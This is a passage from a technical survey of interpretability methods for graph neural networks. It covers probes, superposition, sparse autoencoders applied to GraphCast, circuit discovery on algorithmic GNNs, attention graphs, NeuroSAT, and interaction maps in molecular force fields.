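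The most recent of these studies tracks how the probe's uncertainty changes between layers. Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026), in *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, train a linear probe at each layer to predict a node's own class and compute

$$\tilde H_\ell(v) = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p_c$ is the probability the probe gives to class $c$. The result is 0 if the probe is certain and 1 if it considers all classes equally likely. Across 24 combinations of dataset and model, a rise in this entropy from the input to the last layer went with a fall in the probe's accuracy (a correlation of −0.67). The change in Dirichlet energy, the usual measure of over-smoothing, had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.07). Entropy has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same probe as the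 accuracy.

The entropy curves also helped distinguish two failures on synthetic graphs. When most links joined nodes of different classes, entropy rose from the first layer in both a four-layer and a ten-layer GCN, so even the first round of averaging over neighbours was harmful. When most links joined nodes of the same class, entropy fell in the four-layer model and rose only in the ten-layer one, which points to over-smoothing.

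None of these four studies trained a probe to recover a particular feature of a distant node from one node's vector. Marked PathCopy would suit such a test because the source's label is unrelated to the other nodes. Probes at each node along GatedGCN's line could show how far the label travels. If a probe could recover the label at the query, 15 hops away, the later steps must not have used it. If probes could no longer recover it after 11 hops, the label probably weakened along the way.

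### Superposition

Even if a signal from a distant node arrives, it may be hard to separate from local information. One possible reason is superposition, where a network stores several features in overlapping directions of the same vector. The overlap is unavoidable when the network represents more features than the vector has entries, because that many directions can't all be at right angles.

Suppose a node's vector is $h = x\,u + y\,w$, where $x$ is a distant signal, $y$ is a local one, and $u$ and $w$ are unit vectors with cosine similarity $\rho$. Measuring $h$ along $u$ gives $x + \rho y$. If $x = 0.1$, $y = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the reading is 0.4, and three quarters of it comes from the local signal. A trained probe can avoid this by measuring at right angles to $w$, but that reduces the distant signal to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its strength. The signal keeps 95% of its strength when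 $\rho = 0.3$ but only 44% when $\rho = 0.9$, which makes it easier for noise to hide. If the vector encodes more features than it has entries, no direction measures one feature while avoiding all the others.

In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) measured this overlap in GCN, GIN and GAT models. Their first dataset consists of chains of 20 nodes, and most nodes have one of 16 types. The model must report every type that appears on two adjacent nodes. They varied the width of the last hidden layer and used linear probes to find the directions for a node's own type and for its neighbours' types.

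As the width grew, the overlap fell, rose near 16 entries, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues suggest that near 16 the extra width goes into forming new features, and only later into spreading them out. In the widest models, the vectors for whole graphs had almost no unnecessary overlap, although the node vectors often overlapped about as much as random directions would, or more. The final pooling step can therefore separate features that remain mixed in the node vectors.

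The second dataset tests the effect of the graph's shape. Every node starts with only its number of links, and the model must recognise graphs that contain both a triangle and a hexagon, or both a square and a pentagon. The node vectors had 16 entries for just four kinds of cycle, so there was plenty of room. Even so, many of the 250 training runs per model had at least one pair of cycle directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, ignoring the sign:

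| Model | Node vectors, mean pooling | Node vectors, max pooling | Graph vectors, mean pooling | Graph vectors, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |

The overlap was usually between cycles of similar length, such as triangles and squares. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which has to reuse many of the same short walks to detect cycles of similar length. Some models with perfect accuracy also had strong overlap, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that an auditor can separate the features.

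Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each entry across all nodes. If two cycle detectors shared an entry, the stronger one would hide the other, so training favours separating them. Max pooling reduced the overlap in the node vectors of all three models, but only slightly in GIN and GAT. In those two models, the graph vectors overlapped more often than with mean pooling. In further tests on the chains, replacing the sum over neighbours in the last layer with an operation closer to a maximum reliably reduced the overlap in the node vectors.

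These features all come from within a few hops. A distant signal could be harder to read because it is often weaker and shares its entries with many nearer signals. This overlap also complicates tests of whether a model uses the signal. If an auditor removes the direction that a probe found, any local feature that shares the direction changes too, and that may change the prediction.

### Sparse autoencoders and GraphCast

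A probe can find only properties that the auditor thought to test. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the vectors themselves and rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that such techniques have not yet been used extensively on weather models.

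MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied one to GraphCast, DeepMind's GNN for weather forecasting. GraphCast passes messages between 40,962 points on the globe for 16 layers, and each point has a vector of 512 numbers. The researchers collected the vectors from layer 8, using weather records for every six hours over 40 years. Their autoencoder computes

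$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v_i - b)\big), \qquad \hat v_i = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha_i + b$$

The vector $v_i$ belongs to point $i$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to 0, so with $k = 2$ it turns (0.2, 3, 0.1, 1.5) into (0, 3, 0, 1.5). Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to make $\hat v_i$ as close as possible to $v_i$. In the most closely studied version, $\alpha_i$ has 4,096 entries, at most 32 of them nonzero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction.

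To find a feature for tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette compared each feature with maps on which people had marked the storms. The best one followed individual storms in all the major ocean basins. Its F1 score was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for the best single entry of the original vectors. F1 combines the share of storm points found with the share of detections that were correct. A linear probe on all 512 entries would be a stronger comparison because, like a feature, it could combine entries.

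Some features matched atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, but a single entry of the original vectors already scored 0.30 for these. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a large pressure system stalls (the best score was 0.1). GraphCast may still represent blocking in a form that this method does not capture. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) questions whether straight directions suit atmospheric data, and gives each feature its own learned response curve, which can include thresholds and saturation.

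Two other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, but they acknowledge showing only a correlation. Sea ice and many of the model's inputs follow the seasons. An autoencoder trained on an untrained GraphCast also produced seasonal features, though its strongest features mainly marked fixed regions of the globe. A stricter test would check whether the sea-ice features also track the ice in unusual years.

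For the cyclone feature, they went further and changed its strength during forecasts of Hurricane Ida in 2021. They kept the part of each vector that the autoencoder could not reproduce, so the change amounts to

$$v_i' = v_i + \gamma\, \alpha_{i,f}\, w_f$$

where $\alpha_{i,f}$ is the feature's strength at point $i$ and $w_f$ is its direction. A positive $\gamma$ amplifies the feature and a negative one weakens it. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes. They applied this at layer 8 in each of the 40 six-hour steps of a ten-day forecast, with $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5.

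The storm grew stronger as $\gamma$ increased and weaker as $\gamma$ decreased. When $\gamma$ was 0.5, the storm grew without limit, but at the other values it roughly kept its path and weakened over land. For moderate changes in $\gamma$, the wind speeds also stayed in balance with the air pressure around the eye. Other storms responded similarly.

The experiment shows that GraphCast's later layers respond to this direction, which a probe alone could not establish. It doesn't show how much an ordinary forecast depends on the feature, because the researchers never removed it completely and other features may carry information about the storm. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the realistic winds reflect the model's concept of a cyclone or its ability to correct a disturbance. They think the feature could help trace circuits, the internal connections that produce a behaviour.

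The experiment also doesn't show where the information about the storm came from. GraphCast's grid starts as an icosahedron with 12 corners, and the designers kept the original links, each about 7,000 km long, when they added finer points. Any point is at most six hops from one of those corners, so by layer 8 its vector can include information from thousands of kilometres away. The cyclone feature might depend only on winds near the storm, or also on distant pressure systems. Some features matched the structure of the grid, and an auditor could mistake one of these for a weather pattern.

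An auditor could find the sources by treating the feature's strength as the output and measuring each input's influence on it. The measured influence is zero wherever TopK has switched the feature off, so the auditor should also replace the weather in distant regions with weather from other days and check whether the feature changes. MacMillan and Ouellette analysed only the vectors of the points, but GraphCast also has a vector for each link, which it updates in every layer. A signal travelling from a distant region to the storm could be stored in the link vectors, where their autoencoder would not detect it.

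## Recovering the circuit that does the computation

MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened a storm in GraphCast's forecast by changing one direction in the model's vectors, but they did not trace which connections write to that direction or read from it. A circuit is a small subset of a network's internal connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Recovering one can reveal the rule that turns inputs into a prediction, which attributions and probes do not show.

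### The model's graph and the input's graph

A circuit is part of the model's computation graph, which is separate from the input graph. Each vertex of the computation graph is a component of the network, here a single neuron. Neuron $i$ connects to neuron $j$ if the output of $i$ is part of the input to $j$.

He and colleagues' main model has 18,240 connections whether its input has three nodes or 200. For a 200-node graph, a circuit with a separate copy of each neuron for every node would have at least 3.6 million connections and would apply only to that graph. Because He and colleagues want one circuit for all graphs, they keep a single copy of each neuron.

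### Activation patching and its shortcut

Activation patching tests a connection by changing what passes along it. The auditor runs the model on a clean input $x$ and on a corrupted input $x'$, then repeats the clean run but gives neuron $j$ the value that neuron $i$ had in the corrupted run. The score of the connection is

$$\mathrm{ActPatch}(i,j) = \mathcal{L}\big(\Psi(x),\, \Psi^{\setminus(i,j)}(x)\big)$$

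where $\Psi$ is the model, $\Psi^{\setminus(i,j)}$ is the model with that connection altered, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Some versions set the connection's signal to zero instead. Automated circuit discovery, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, works backwards from the output and removes every connection whose loss barely degrades the result.

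The choice of corrupted input determines what patching can find. If the clean and corrupted road maps have the same road lengths, a connection that carries only lengths scores 0, however important it is. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes a similar problem in language models, where the best circuit depends on the prompts and the evaluation method.

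Patching is also slow, because it needs a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores from two forward runs and one backward pass:

$$\mathrm{EAP}_{(i,j)} = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the clean and corrupted activations of neuron $i$, and the derivative measures how strongly the loss changes with the input to neuron $j$.

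Like Input×Gradient, this estimate misses effects where the model's output is flat. The EAP-IG variant reduces the problem by averaging the slope at points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. He et al. use 20 steps, so the calculation takes about 20 times as long.

### How MINAR adapts patching to graphs

MINAR, the method of He and colleagues, corrupts the features of the nodes and links but keeps the graph itself. Every activation in the clean run then has a counterpart at the same node in the corrupted run. Since a neuron is active at every node, MINAR averages its scores over the nodes:

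$$\mathrm{EAP}_{(i,j)}(G,G') = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v}{\partial \psi_j}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_v$ compares the clean and corrupted predictions at node $v$. It then averages over many graphs and takes the absolute value of the result.

Both averages can understate a connection's importance. Scores of 5 at one node and −5 at another cancel, because the absolute value is taken after averaging. A connection that matters only for a rare distant signal may score 1 at a single node in a graph of 200 and 0 at the others, which gives an average of 0.005.

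MINAR builds the circuit from complete paths, because keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave fragments that aren't connected to the input or output. It takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit and adds the path from input to output that contains it and has the largest total score. It repeats this a chosen number of times. Because the computation graph has no loops, finding each path takes time proportional to the graph's size. The result is always a working subnetwork that the auditor can run on its own.

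### The Bellman-Ford circuit

He and colleagues first tested MINAR on a model whose smallest possible circuit was already known. It has two layers, takes the minimum over neighbours, and learns to compute two steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, had worked out how many nonzero weights such a network needs. For $L$ layers, $K$ steps of the algorithm and small networks of $m$ layers inside each update, the number is

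$$mL + mK + K$$

The update networks need at least one weight in each of their layers, which gives $mL$ weights. In each of the $K$ steps, the network that builds messages also needs one weight per layer, plus an extra one at its input because it takes both the neighbour's distance and the length of the link as inputs. With $m = L = K = 2$, the total is 10. Each further step adds five more if it has its own layer.

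Nerem and colleagues also proved that when a loss penalises nonzero weights, any network that comes close enough to its minimum must compute these distances on any graph, to within a small proportional error. They trained with a related penalty on graphs of at most six nodes and tested on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes. They corrupted the inputs by setting all link lengths to 0 and swapping the starting values, so that the source began at 1,000 and every other node at 0.

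| Network | Connections | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Model without the circuit | 18,230 | 21,871 |

The ten connections are therefore sufficient and necessary for the behaviour on these graphs. The size of the last number means little, though, because the loss becomes very large when predictions approach zero. It sums $|1 - y/\hat y|$ over the nodes within two steps of the source, where $y$ is the true distance and $\hat y$ is the prediction. A node with a true distance of 5 and a prediction of 0.001 adds 4,999 to the loss.

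This was also an easy case for circuit discovery, because the penalty had pushed the model towards using few weights. Ranking connections by the size of their weights, without patching, found the same ten. The experiment confirms that MINAR can recover a known circuit, but doesn't show that patching is better than reading the weights directly.

The circuit was much harder to read earlier in training. The full model already did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, when the circuit that MINAR extracted had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 rounds and to 10 by 3,000. A developer who wants a model that auditors can inspect may therefore have to keep training after its accuracy stops improving. Models trained from other random starts had functionally identical circuits made of different neurons, so an auditor has to locate the circuit again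 after retraining.

In another version, the minimum over neighbours left out the node's own current distance, and the update network had to make that comparison itself. The 17-connection circuit shows how it did so. If $a$ is the best distance offered by a neighbour and $b$ is the node's own, the network computes approximately

$$\min(a,b) = a - \max(0,\, a-b)$$

For $a = 7$ and $b = 5$, this gives 7 − 2 = 5. An attribution could have shown that both numbers mattered, but not that the model kept the smaller one.

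### A shortcut that the tests did not expose

He and colleagues also applied MINAR to their network that derives reachability from distances. The network had a separate input marking the source for the reachability task, so it could have run breadth-first search independently. On the test graphs, it determined with 100% accuracy whether each node was reachable within two steps.

MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432, almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The reachability output is

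$$-0.2927\,n + 2.6463$$

where $n$ is the neuron that holds the model's scaled estimate of the distance. The output is positive, meaning "reachable", when $n$ is below about 9. The model has learned that a node is reachable if its estimated distance is short enough.

The test graphs could not distinguish this rule from the correct one, because unreachable nodes keep their starting value of 1,000 and any cutoff between the ordinary distances and 1,000 gives perfect accuracy. The test graphs were far larger than the training graphs, but apparently none contained a reachable node with a distance above the cutoff. A relief agency using such a model might wrongly conclude that no road leads to a village because the road is long.

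One way to test the circuit would be to multiply all link lengths by the same number. This leaves reachability unchanged, but at some point it should push the model's estimates past the cutoff and change its answers. He and colleagues do not report this test, so the failure remains a prediction from the weights. Their circuit alone gets 98.3% of reachability answers right, compared with 100% for the full model, so some connections outside the circuit matter too.

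*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) states that a proposed algorithm should match a model's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. Breadth-first search matches every reachability answer in this test, but it does not describe how the model computes them. This difference matters to an auditor because it determines which unfamiliar graphs the model may fail on.

### Seven algorithms in one model

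The largest model that He and colleagues examined performs seven graph tasks. A separate encoder and decoder for each task surround a shared two-layer GNN with 99,712 connections, which the model applies repeatedly. It trained on random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. The table compares its accuracy on new graphs of 16 and 80 nodes:

| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
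| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Articulation points (nodes whose removal splits the graph) | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges (links whose removal splits the graph) | 78.7% | 88.2% |

For most tasks, circuits chosen by attribution patching preserved the model's behaviour better than those chosen by weight size. A simpler score, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, often did even better, although it had been the only method to miss the ten-connection circuit in the Bellman-Ford model. No scoring method was best in both experiments.

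Related tasks used many of the same connections. Dijkstra's, Prim's and Bellman-Ford algorithms formed one group, and depth-first search, articulation points and bridges formed another. He and colleagues suggest that this sharing may explain why training on related tasks together helps with each.

Some of the overlap was almost certain in advance. The Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford tasks have the same inputs and the same target output, the previous node on the shortest path, so a model is unlikely to compute them differently. The corruption also limits what we can learn from the circuits for articulation points and bridges. The correct answers depend only on how the nodes are linked, but the corrupted graphs keep all the links and remove only the numbers that label the nodes' positions. The scores therefore identify connections in the model that respond to the labels. He and colleagues acknowledge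 that altering the links is an option for these tasks.

The model gets fewer than half of the spanning-tree answers right on 80-node graphs, so its circuit there can't be a correct implementation of Prim's algorithm, even if it faithfully reproduces the model's behavior.

### What the circuits reveal about distance

The Bellman-Ford models have two layers, so their circuits cannot contain a dependency longer than two hops. Many of the larger test graphs are either complete graphs, in which every node is one hop from every other, or random graphs with half of all possible links, in which nearly all pairs lie within two hops. These graphs test whether the rule works with more nodes, but not whether it works over longer distances.

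The seven-task model can reach further because it applies its layers repeatedly. However, nodes in its 80-node graphs average about 4 to 13 neighbours, so most pairs are only two or three hops apart. Its circuits also don't show at which repetition a connection mattered.

Averaging over nodes removes the remaining information about distance. The Bellman-Ford circuit shows that the model adds a link's length to a neighbour's distance and keeps the smallest sum, but not which road determined the answer for a particular junction. The published score multiplies a neuron's change at node $v$ by a derivative of the loss at the same node, so it has no separate index for the node where the information started.

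An auditor could find the source by corrupting one distant node at a time, scoring connections by their effect on the prediction at one chosen node, and keeping the scores for each corrupted node separate. In Marked PathCopy, this could show which neurons carry the source's label along the line. He et al. did not try this method, and it would require a separate analysis for every source.

### Attention graphs

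Some researchers study graph transformers by tracing attention between nodes instead of connections between neurons. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) average the attention matrices of each layer's heads (attention operations that run in parallel), then multiply the averages across layers. They treat the product as an attention graph, whose links show how much one node attends to another.

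They compared a transformer biased towards nearby nodes with an unbiased one. To see whether the models had recovered the original links, they kept about as many of the strongest attention links as the input graph has links and measured the overlap with an F1 score. Cora is the citation network from earlier experiments, and the other three datasets are university web pages, where most links join pages of different types. The results for two layers with two heads each were:

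| | Cora | Cornell | Texas | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, biased | 86% | 62% | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy, unbiased | 69% | 70% | 77% | 81% |
| Overlap with original links, biased | 38% | 49% | 47% | 41% |
| Overlap with original links, unbiased | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

On Texas and Wisconsin, the two designs are about equally accurate, but their attention follows very different patterns. In the biased models, each node attends mainly to nearby nodes and often to itself. In the unbiased models, attention hardly depends on hop distance, but a few nodes receive a lot of attention from all the others. El and colleagues call these "reference nodes" and suggest that the model classifies a page by comparing it with them.

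If that is right, every prediction depends on the same few nodes, wherever they are in the graph. In a credit model, a handful of strangers could affect every applicant's score. A distance profile would spread their influence over many distances and might look like a harmless global average. But El and colleagues did not test whether altering the reference nodes changes the predictions, and attention weights alone cannot show that it would.

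The multiplication also leaves out the skip connections, so it understates information that reaches a node in one layer and stays there. El and colleagues add that it may miss the effects of nonlinear operations between layers. They tested at most two layers with two heads.

*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses similar products to score the links in models that attend only to neighbours. In its two-layer example, the link from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last. Information that crosses the link in the first layer must then stay at node 27 through the last layer, where the node weights its own value by 0.25. The link's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas averaging the link's weights over the two layers would give 0.575. The correction matters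 more in deeper models, where early messages pass through more layers, but the reported results are for two and three layers.

### A model that runs for 500 steps

Circuit studies of deeper GNNs are hard to find. He and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, MINAR is the first use of automated circuit discovery on GNNs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transferring such methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

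*Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of a deeper model. It examines NeuroSAT, a GNN that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018) showed that NeuroSAT can solve larger problems than it was trained on by running more steps. A formula consists of clauses such as "x or not-y or not-z", each of which needs at least one true part. The input graph has a node for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation, with links from each clause to its parts.

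Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 steps on formulas with up to 2,000 variables and found that two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation in its vectors. Along the main direction, the sign gives a variable's current value and the size reflects its support, the number of clauses that only this variable satisfies. For example, if x, y and z are all true, x alone satisfies the clause above, and changing x would leave it unsatisfied.

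They summarise NeuroSAT as a short algorithm. It starts by giving each variable the value that appears most often in the formula. By step 30 its vectors encode support, and from then on it changes fewer than two variables per step on average, mostly ones with little or no support. A variable's support depends only on its clauses and the other variables in them, all within two hops. Repeating a short-range rule hundreds of times can therefore produce a long-range dependency, which an auditor who examined a single step would not see.

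This algorithm summarizes patterns in the vectors, and Shoham and colleagues say that it does not exactly mirror what NeuroSAT does. They make no claim about what guides the first 30 steps, when the model changes tens of variables at a time. They did not patch the two directions to test whether later steps use them. They also modified a standard solver to use support. It found solutions faster than the original solver but more slowly than NeuroSAT, so the summary probably leaves out something useful.

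They also trained a simpler GNN, with 91% fewer weights, to imitate NeuroSAT's vectors. They describe its accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's, but their detailed results show a gap on hard problems. On formulas with 4.2 clauses per variable, the simpler model solved 23% and NeuroSAT solved 58%.

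## What inspection has found in models of molecules, weather and electricity demand

Researchers have so far recovered circuits mainly from models of textbook algorithms. People who build GNNs for molecules, weather and electricity demand inspect them with walk scores, derivatives and comparisons between models. An auditor can check these results against outside knowledge, because chemists and meteorologists often know roughly how much a distant input should matter.

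### Molecular force fields

A force field predicts a molecule's energy from the elements and positions of its atoms. The derivatives of the energy with respect to the positions give the force on every atom. A simulation uses these forces to move the atoms a tiny step, calculates the new forces, and repeats this millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but too slow for so many steps, so chemists train GNNs to approximate their results.

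Bonds between adjacent atoms account for most of a molecule's energy. Forces between distant atoms are much weaker, but they help determine how a protein folds. Most GNN force fields link only atoms that lie within a cutoff distance. Raising the cutoff takes much more computation because the number of neighbours grows with the cube of the distance, so doubling it gives each atom about eight times as many.

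Designers want to know which distant atoms their models need. Earlier work on sGDML, a force field without a cutoff, found that interactions up to 15 ångströms (Å) were crucial for accuracy. That distance was about the size of the molecules and roughly ten times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. But removing many of the individual long-range interactions did not reduce accuracy, so only some distant pairs of atoms mattered.

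To see which pairs a trained GNN relies on, Esders and colleagues applied GNN-LRP, the method that divides a prediction among walks, to two popular designs called SchNet and PaiNN. They turned each walk's score $R_{\mathcal W}$ into a share of the total:

$$P(\mathcal W) = \frac{|R_{\mathcal W}|}{\sum_{\mathcal W'} |R_{\mathcal W'}|}$$

The length of a walk is the greatest distance in space between any two atoms on it. The interaction range is the length of the longest walk whose share is at least a thousandth of the largest share. The interaction strength of two atoms is the total share of all walks that visit both.

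In the earlier path example, the walks a → a → a, a → b → a and c → b → a scored 1/4, 1/6 and 1, so their shares are 3/17, 2/17 and 12/17. If neighbouring nodes are 1.5 Å apart, the longest walk covers 3 Å, which is the range. The interaction strength is 12/17 between a and c, but 14/17 between a and b because the walk from c also visits b. A pair of atoms can therefore score highly because a third atom's information passes through one of them to the other. Interaction strength describes the model's calculation, not the force between two atoms.

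A simpler test would move one atom and record how the energy assigned to another changes. Esders and colleagues avoided it because moving an atom changes its distance to all the others, so it is hard to tell which pair caused the energy change.

### Four chemical principles

Esders and colleagues then asked whether the models had learned four principles that nobody had built into them:

- The strength of an interaction depends on the elements involved and the property being predicted.
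- A property of the molecule as a whole requires a longer range than one that adds up over its parts.
- Beyond bonded atoms, strength falls as a power of the distance.
- Other atoms nearby affect the strength, so pairs that are equally far apart can differ.

The models followed all of these except the rule about how strength falls with distance.

For the principle about whole-molecule properties, they trained separate models on four properties from QM9, the dataset of small organic molecules. A molecule's energy is roughly the sum of local contributions. The energies of its highest occupied and lowest empty electron orbitals depend on the whole molecule. The interaction ranges were:

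| Predicted property | SchNet | PaiNN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.1 Å | 3.9 Å |
| Dipole moment | 6.3 Å | 4.2 Å |
| Highest occupied orbital | 7.0 Å | 7.0 Å |
| Lowest empty orbital | 7.0 Å | 7.0 Å |

Two different architectures gave almost the same ranges for three of the properties, which suggests that the range reflects the task. The ranges differed for the dipole moment, which Esders and colleagues class as a whole-molecule property. They suggest that PaiNN may build it from local charges and dipoles. If so, PaiNN's shorter range comes from a different way of solving the problem rather than a mistake.

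The architectures agreed much less about bonded atoms. When the models predicted energy, bonds between two nitrogen atoms were the strongest interactions in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. Esders and colleagues can't say which is closer to the truth. A map from one accurate model is therefore poor evidence about chemistry, even if it describes that model correctly.

The violated principle concerns forces such as London dispersion, a weak attraction between all atoms whose energy falls as $1/r^6$ with distance $r$. In models with more than one layer and a short cutoff, an exponential curve fitted the decline in strength better than a power of the distance. Part of the reason is that fewer walks connect distant atoms. With $L$ layers, a cutoff $c$ and an average of $n$ neighbours, the number of walks between atoms at a distance $d$ beyond the cutoff is roughly

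$$n^{\,L - d/c}$$

In a network with three layers, a cutoff of 5 Å and 20 neighbours per atom, about 400 walks connect two atoms just over 5 Å apart, 20 connect atoms 10 Å apart, and only one connects atoms 15 Å apart. The number of walks falls exponentially, by a factor of 20 every 5 Å. A $1/r^6$ law falls by a factor of 64 from 5 to 10 Å but only 11 from 10 to 15 Å, so the exponential falls faster at long distances.

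Training could in principle compensate by giving the few long walks larger scores, but in these models it did not do so enough. The finding reflects the architecture as much as what the models learned. Esders and colleagues conclude that a model with the usual cutoff of 4–5 Å can hardly represent interactions beyond 10 Å, even though three or four layers extend its reach past that distance.

### Accurate force fields that failed in simulation

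A force field can predict energies and forces accurately for test molecules and still break down in a simulation. Esders and colleagues trained five PaiNN models on a 42-atom peptide. They varied the number of layers and adjusted the cutoff so that every model had a reach of 15 Å, enough to span the molecule. With each model, they then ran 30 simulations of two million steps at 500 kelvin (227 °C), starting from ten different shapes. A run failed if the energy left a wide permitted band, which usually meant that an atom had broken away.

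| Layers | Cutoff | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Interaction range | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 Å | 0.13 | 0.25 | 8.6 Å | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 Å | 0.17 | 0.25 | 5.6 Å | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 Å | 0.11 | 0.14 | 4.0 Å | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 Å | 0.28 | 0.27 | 2.9 Å | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 Å | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2.6 Å | 11 of 30 |

Chemists generally regard an energy error of 1 kcal/mol as accurate, and all five models have errors well below that. The single-layer model has the second-lowest energy error but by far the most failures.

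The interaction maps suggested possible reasons for the failures seen in the simulations. In the single-layer model, interaction strength stopped falling with distance at about 5 Å. Pairs at opposite ends of the peptide contributed about as much as pairs a few ångströms apart, which makes no chemical sense. In the five-layer model, strength fell very quickly but varied by a factor of more than 10,000 between pairs at the same distance, even at less than 8 Å. Esders and colleagues suspect that this variation is unphysical and contributes to the failures.

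A more controlled experiment supports the explanation for the single-layer model. Esders and colleagues trained two three-layer models with a cutoff of 15 Å, so that every atom received messages directly from every other atom. One model used the usual cosine function to weaken messages smoothly as the distance approaches the cutoff, and the other had no such function. In its standard form, the cosine function halves a message at 7.5 Å and leaves about a tenth of it at 12 Å. The models' force errors were almost the same, at 0.163 and 0.159 kcal/mol/Å, but one of the 30 simulations failed with the function and 24 failed without it. In the model without the function, interaction strength rose again at long distances.

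These results show that a model can have a serious defect that is not apparent from its test error, but the evidence for a general link between implausible maps and unstable simulations is weak. Esders and colleagues call the differences in force error between their stable and unstable models negligible, but among the models with two to five layers, those with larger energy and force errors failed more often. Only the single-layer model and the model without the cosine function failed for a reason that was not apparent from their errors, which was that they relied too much on distant atoms. Both were PaiNN models of the same peptide.

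The explanation for the five-layer model is weaker still. On the measure that Esders and colleagues use, the variation between pairs at equal distances averaged 2.3 orders of magnitude before training and fell to 1.7 afterwards, so it comes largely from the architecture. Esders and colleagues also chose some of the settings expecting them to produce implausible models. A stronger test would compute the maps of many ordinary force fields, predict which ones will fail, and only then run the simulations.

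In the three-layer model, test error fell early in training, but inspection showed that the interaction range kept growing as the error levelled off. The model apparently learned from each atom's immediate surroundings first, then used more distant atoms to reduce the remaining error. A developer who stops training as soon as the error looks good may therefore get a model with weaker long-range dependencies.

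The training data may also affect a model's range. Esders and colleagues measured three-layer PaiNN models on the same peptide. The range was 4.0 Å for the model trained on that peptide alone, 3.7 Å for one trained on almost all the molecules in the peptide's dataset, and 4.6 Å for one trained on a larger system of four molecules that attract one another. The researchers speculate that distant interactions are harder to learn from many molecules at once because they vary more from one molecule to the next.

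Some force fields now include explicit electrostatic terms, which fix by formula how that part of the energy falls with distance.

### Coarse-grained water and a protein

Many simulations of large systems replace each group of atoms with a single bead. This makes the simulations faster, but the energy then depends more on how three or more beads are arranged. Bonneau and colleagues trained PaiNN and another architecture, SO3Net, on methane and water, with one bead per molecule. They used GNN-LRP to divide the predicted energy among pairs and triples of beads.

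Triples contributed almost nothing in methane but a lot in water, where the walks that never paused at a bead favoured angles of 50 to 60 degrees between neighbouring molecules. The results were the same for both architectures. Bonneau and colleagues also built a model that used only pairs, which reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong. This model is a better check than asking whether an explanation looks sensible, because it doesn't depend on the GNNs or on GNN-LRP.

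The same maps are much less informative about distance. The scores for pairs fall to zero at the cutoff because the cosine function forces them to, so this is not evidence that molecules beyond the cutoff have no effect in real water.

Bonneau and colleagues then modelled NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, using one bead for each amino acid. In the folded state, the pairs that stabilised the protein matched its known internal contacts. One pair in a stable region, the valine at position 3 and the glutamate at position 38, raised the energy, which is plausible because valine repels water and glutamate carries a charge.

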